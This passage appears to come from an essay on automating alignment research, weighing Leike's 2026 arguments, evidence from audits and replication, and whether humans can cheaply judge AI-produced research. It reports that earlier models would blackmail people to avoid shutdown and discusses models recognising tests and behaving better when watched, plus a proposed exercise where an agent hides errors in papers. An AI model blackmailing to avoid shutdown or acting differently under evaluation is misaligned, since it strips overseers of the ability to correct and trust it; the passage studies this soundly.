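When Leike wrote *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026, a few months before both Anthropic experiments, he was more hopeful than he had ever been. His main evidence was automated audits, which he called very imperfect but the best measure available. In these audits, Anthropic's models improved greatly between May and November 2025. Earlier models were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down, and Anthropic reduced this kind of behaviour to essentially zero with a modest amount of new training data.

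The newer models may simply have learned to recognise the audits, but Claude Opus 4.5 provides some evidence against this. Leike's team found and removed a set of training data that was making the model much more aware of being tested. The final model was less aware of tests and also behaved better. If it had been behaving well only because it recognised the tests, it should have behaved worse.

Leike agreed that alignment research is a hard fuzzy task, but he thought a developer could get around the problem. Several areas of alignment already have a usable score. Where a model lacks the judgement to pick good experiments, it can try many. People can then keep the most interesting findings and have models replicate them several times. The August study, which made 150 attempts per failure, later showed that this can work when there is a good score to select by.

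He also argued that researchers should be able to understand the work of a human-level automated researcher, because alignment is their own field.

A reader replied under the essay that closely related models would make related errors, with no independent researchers to catch them. People also could not check the doubtful judgements separately, because an agent makes them throughout a project, for example when it decides what to plot or which pattern to mention. This is a strong objection to relying on replication. An agent can rule out a lucky result by repeating an experiment ten times, but this only makes $m^n$ smaller in the formula above and does not change $q$.

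Leike therefore disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues mostly about how much people gain by reading the work. Leike's approach should be fairly safe up to human level if careful expert readers can spot a shared false assumption. If experts tend to overlook it, being able to follow every step will not help much.

### Whether judging research is easier than producing it

OpenAI's 2022 plan assumed that people can judge alignment research much more easily than they can produce it. The 2026 experiments support this for research whose results can be scored reliably. Wen and colleagues reported that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. They expected this to change if developers kept rewarding agents only for results, because the agents might then find methods that work but that nobody can understand.

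Code and mathematics provide similar evidence. According to ZenML's *Deploying agentic code review at scale with GPT-5 Codex*, OpenAI observed that checking a code change can take much less computation than writing one. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models solved difficult maths problems and then checked their own solutions step by step. All three judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had solved correctly. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a model checking a step only has to say whether it is correct. If 30% of the steps in a solution are correct, a model that guesses at random will still judge about half of them correctly.

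Even when judging an idea is easier than producing one, judging can become the main cost once AI produces the ideas. In the August study, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, and a human researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, or about $6 for each of 150 methods. A person who spends eight hours on an idea costs $1,200. If another person could judge the idea in one hour, for $150, judging would cost one-eighth as much as producing it by hand, but more than 20 times as much as having an agent produce it. Chen and colleagues avoided this cost because a computer did the scoring. For conceptual research, people would have to read a large share of the ideas to find the good ones, or trust an AI system to choose for them.

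None of these experiments tested the claim on the research that matters most for handing over control, such as deciding whether the evidence about a new model is good enough to justify trusting it. The nearest evidence is discouraging. In OpenAI's 2024 study, AI critiques did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to difficult programming problems.

Bowkis and colleagues suggested a more direct test. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would use AI to look for them. The organisers would know where every error was, so they could count and classify the ones the second team missed.
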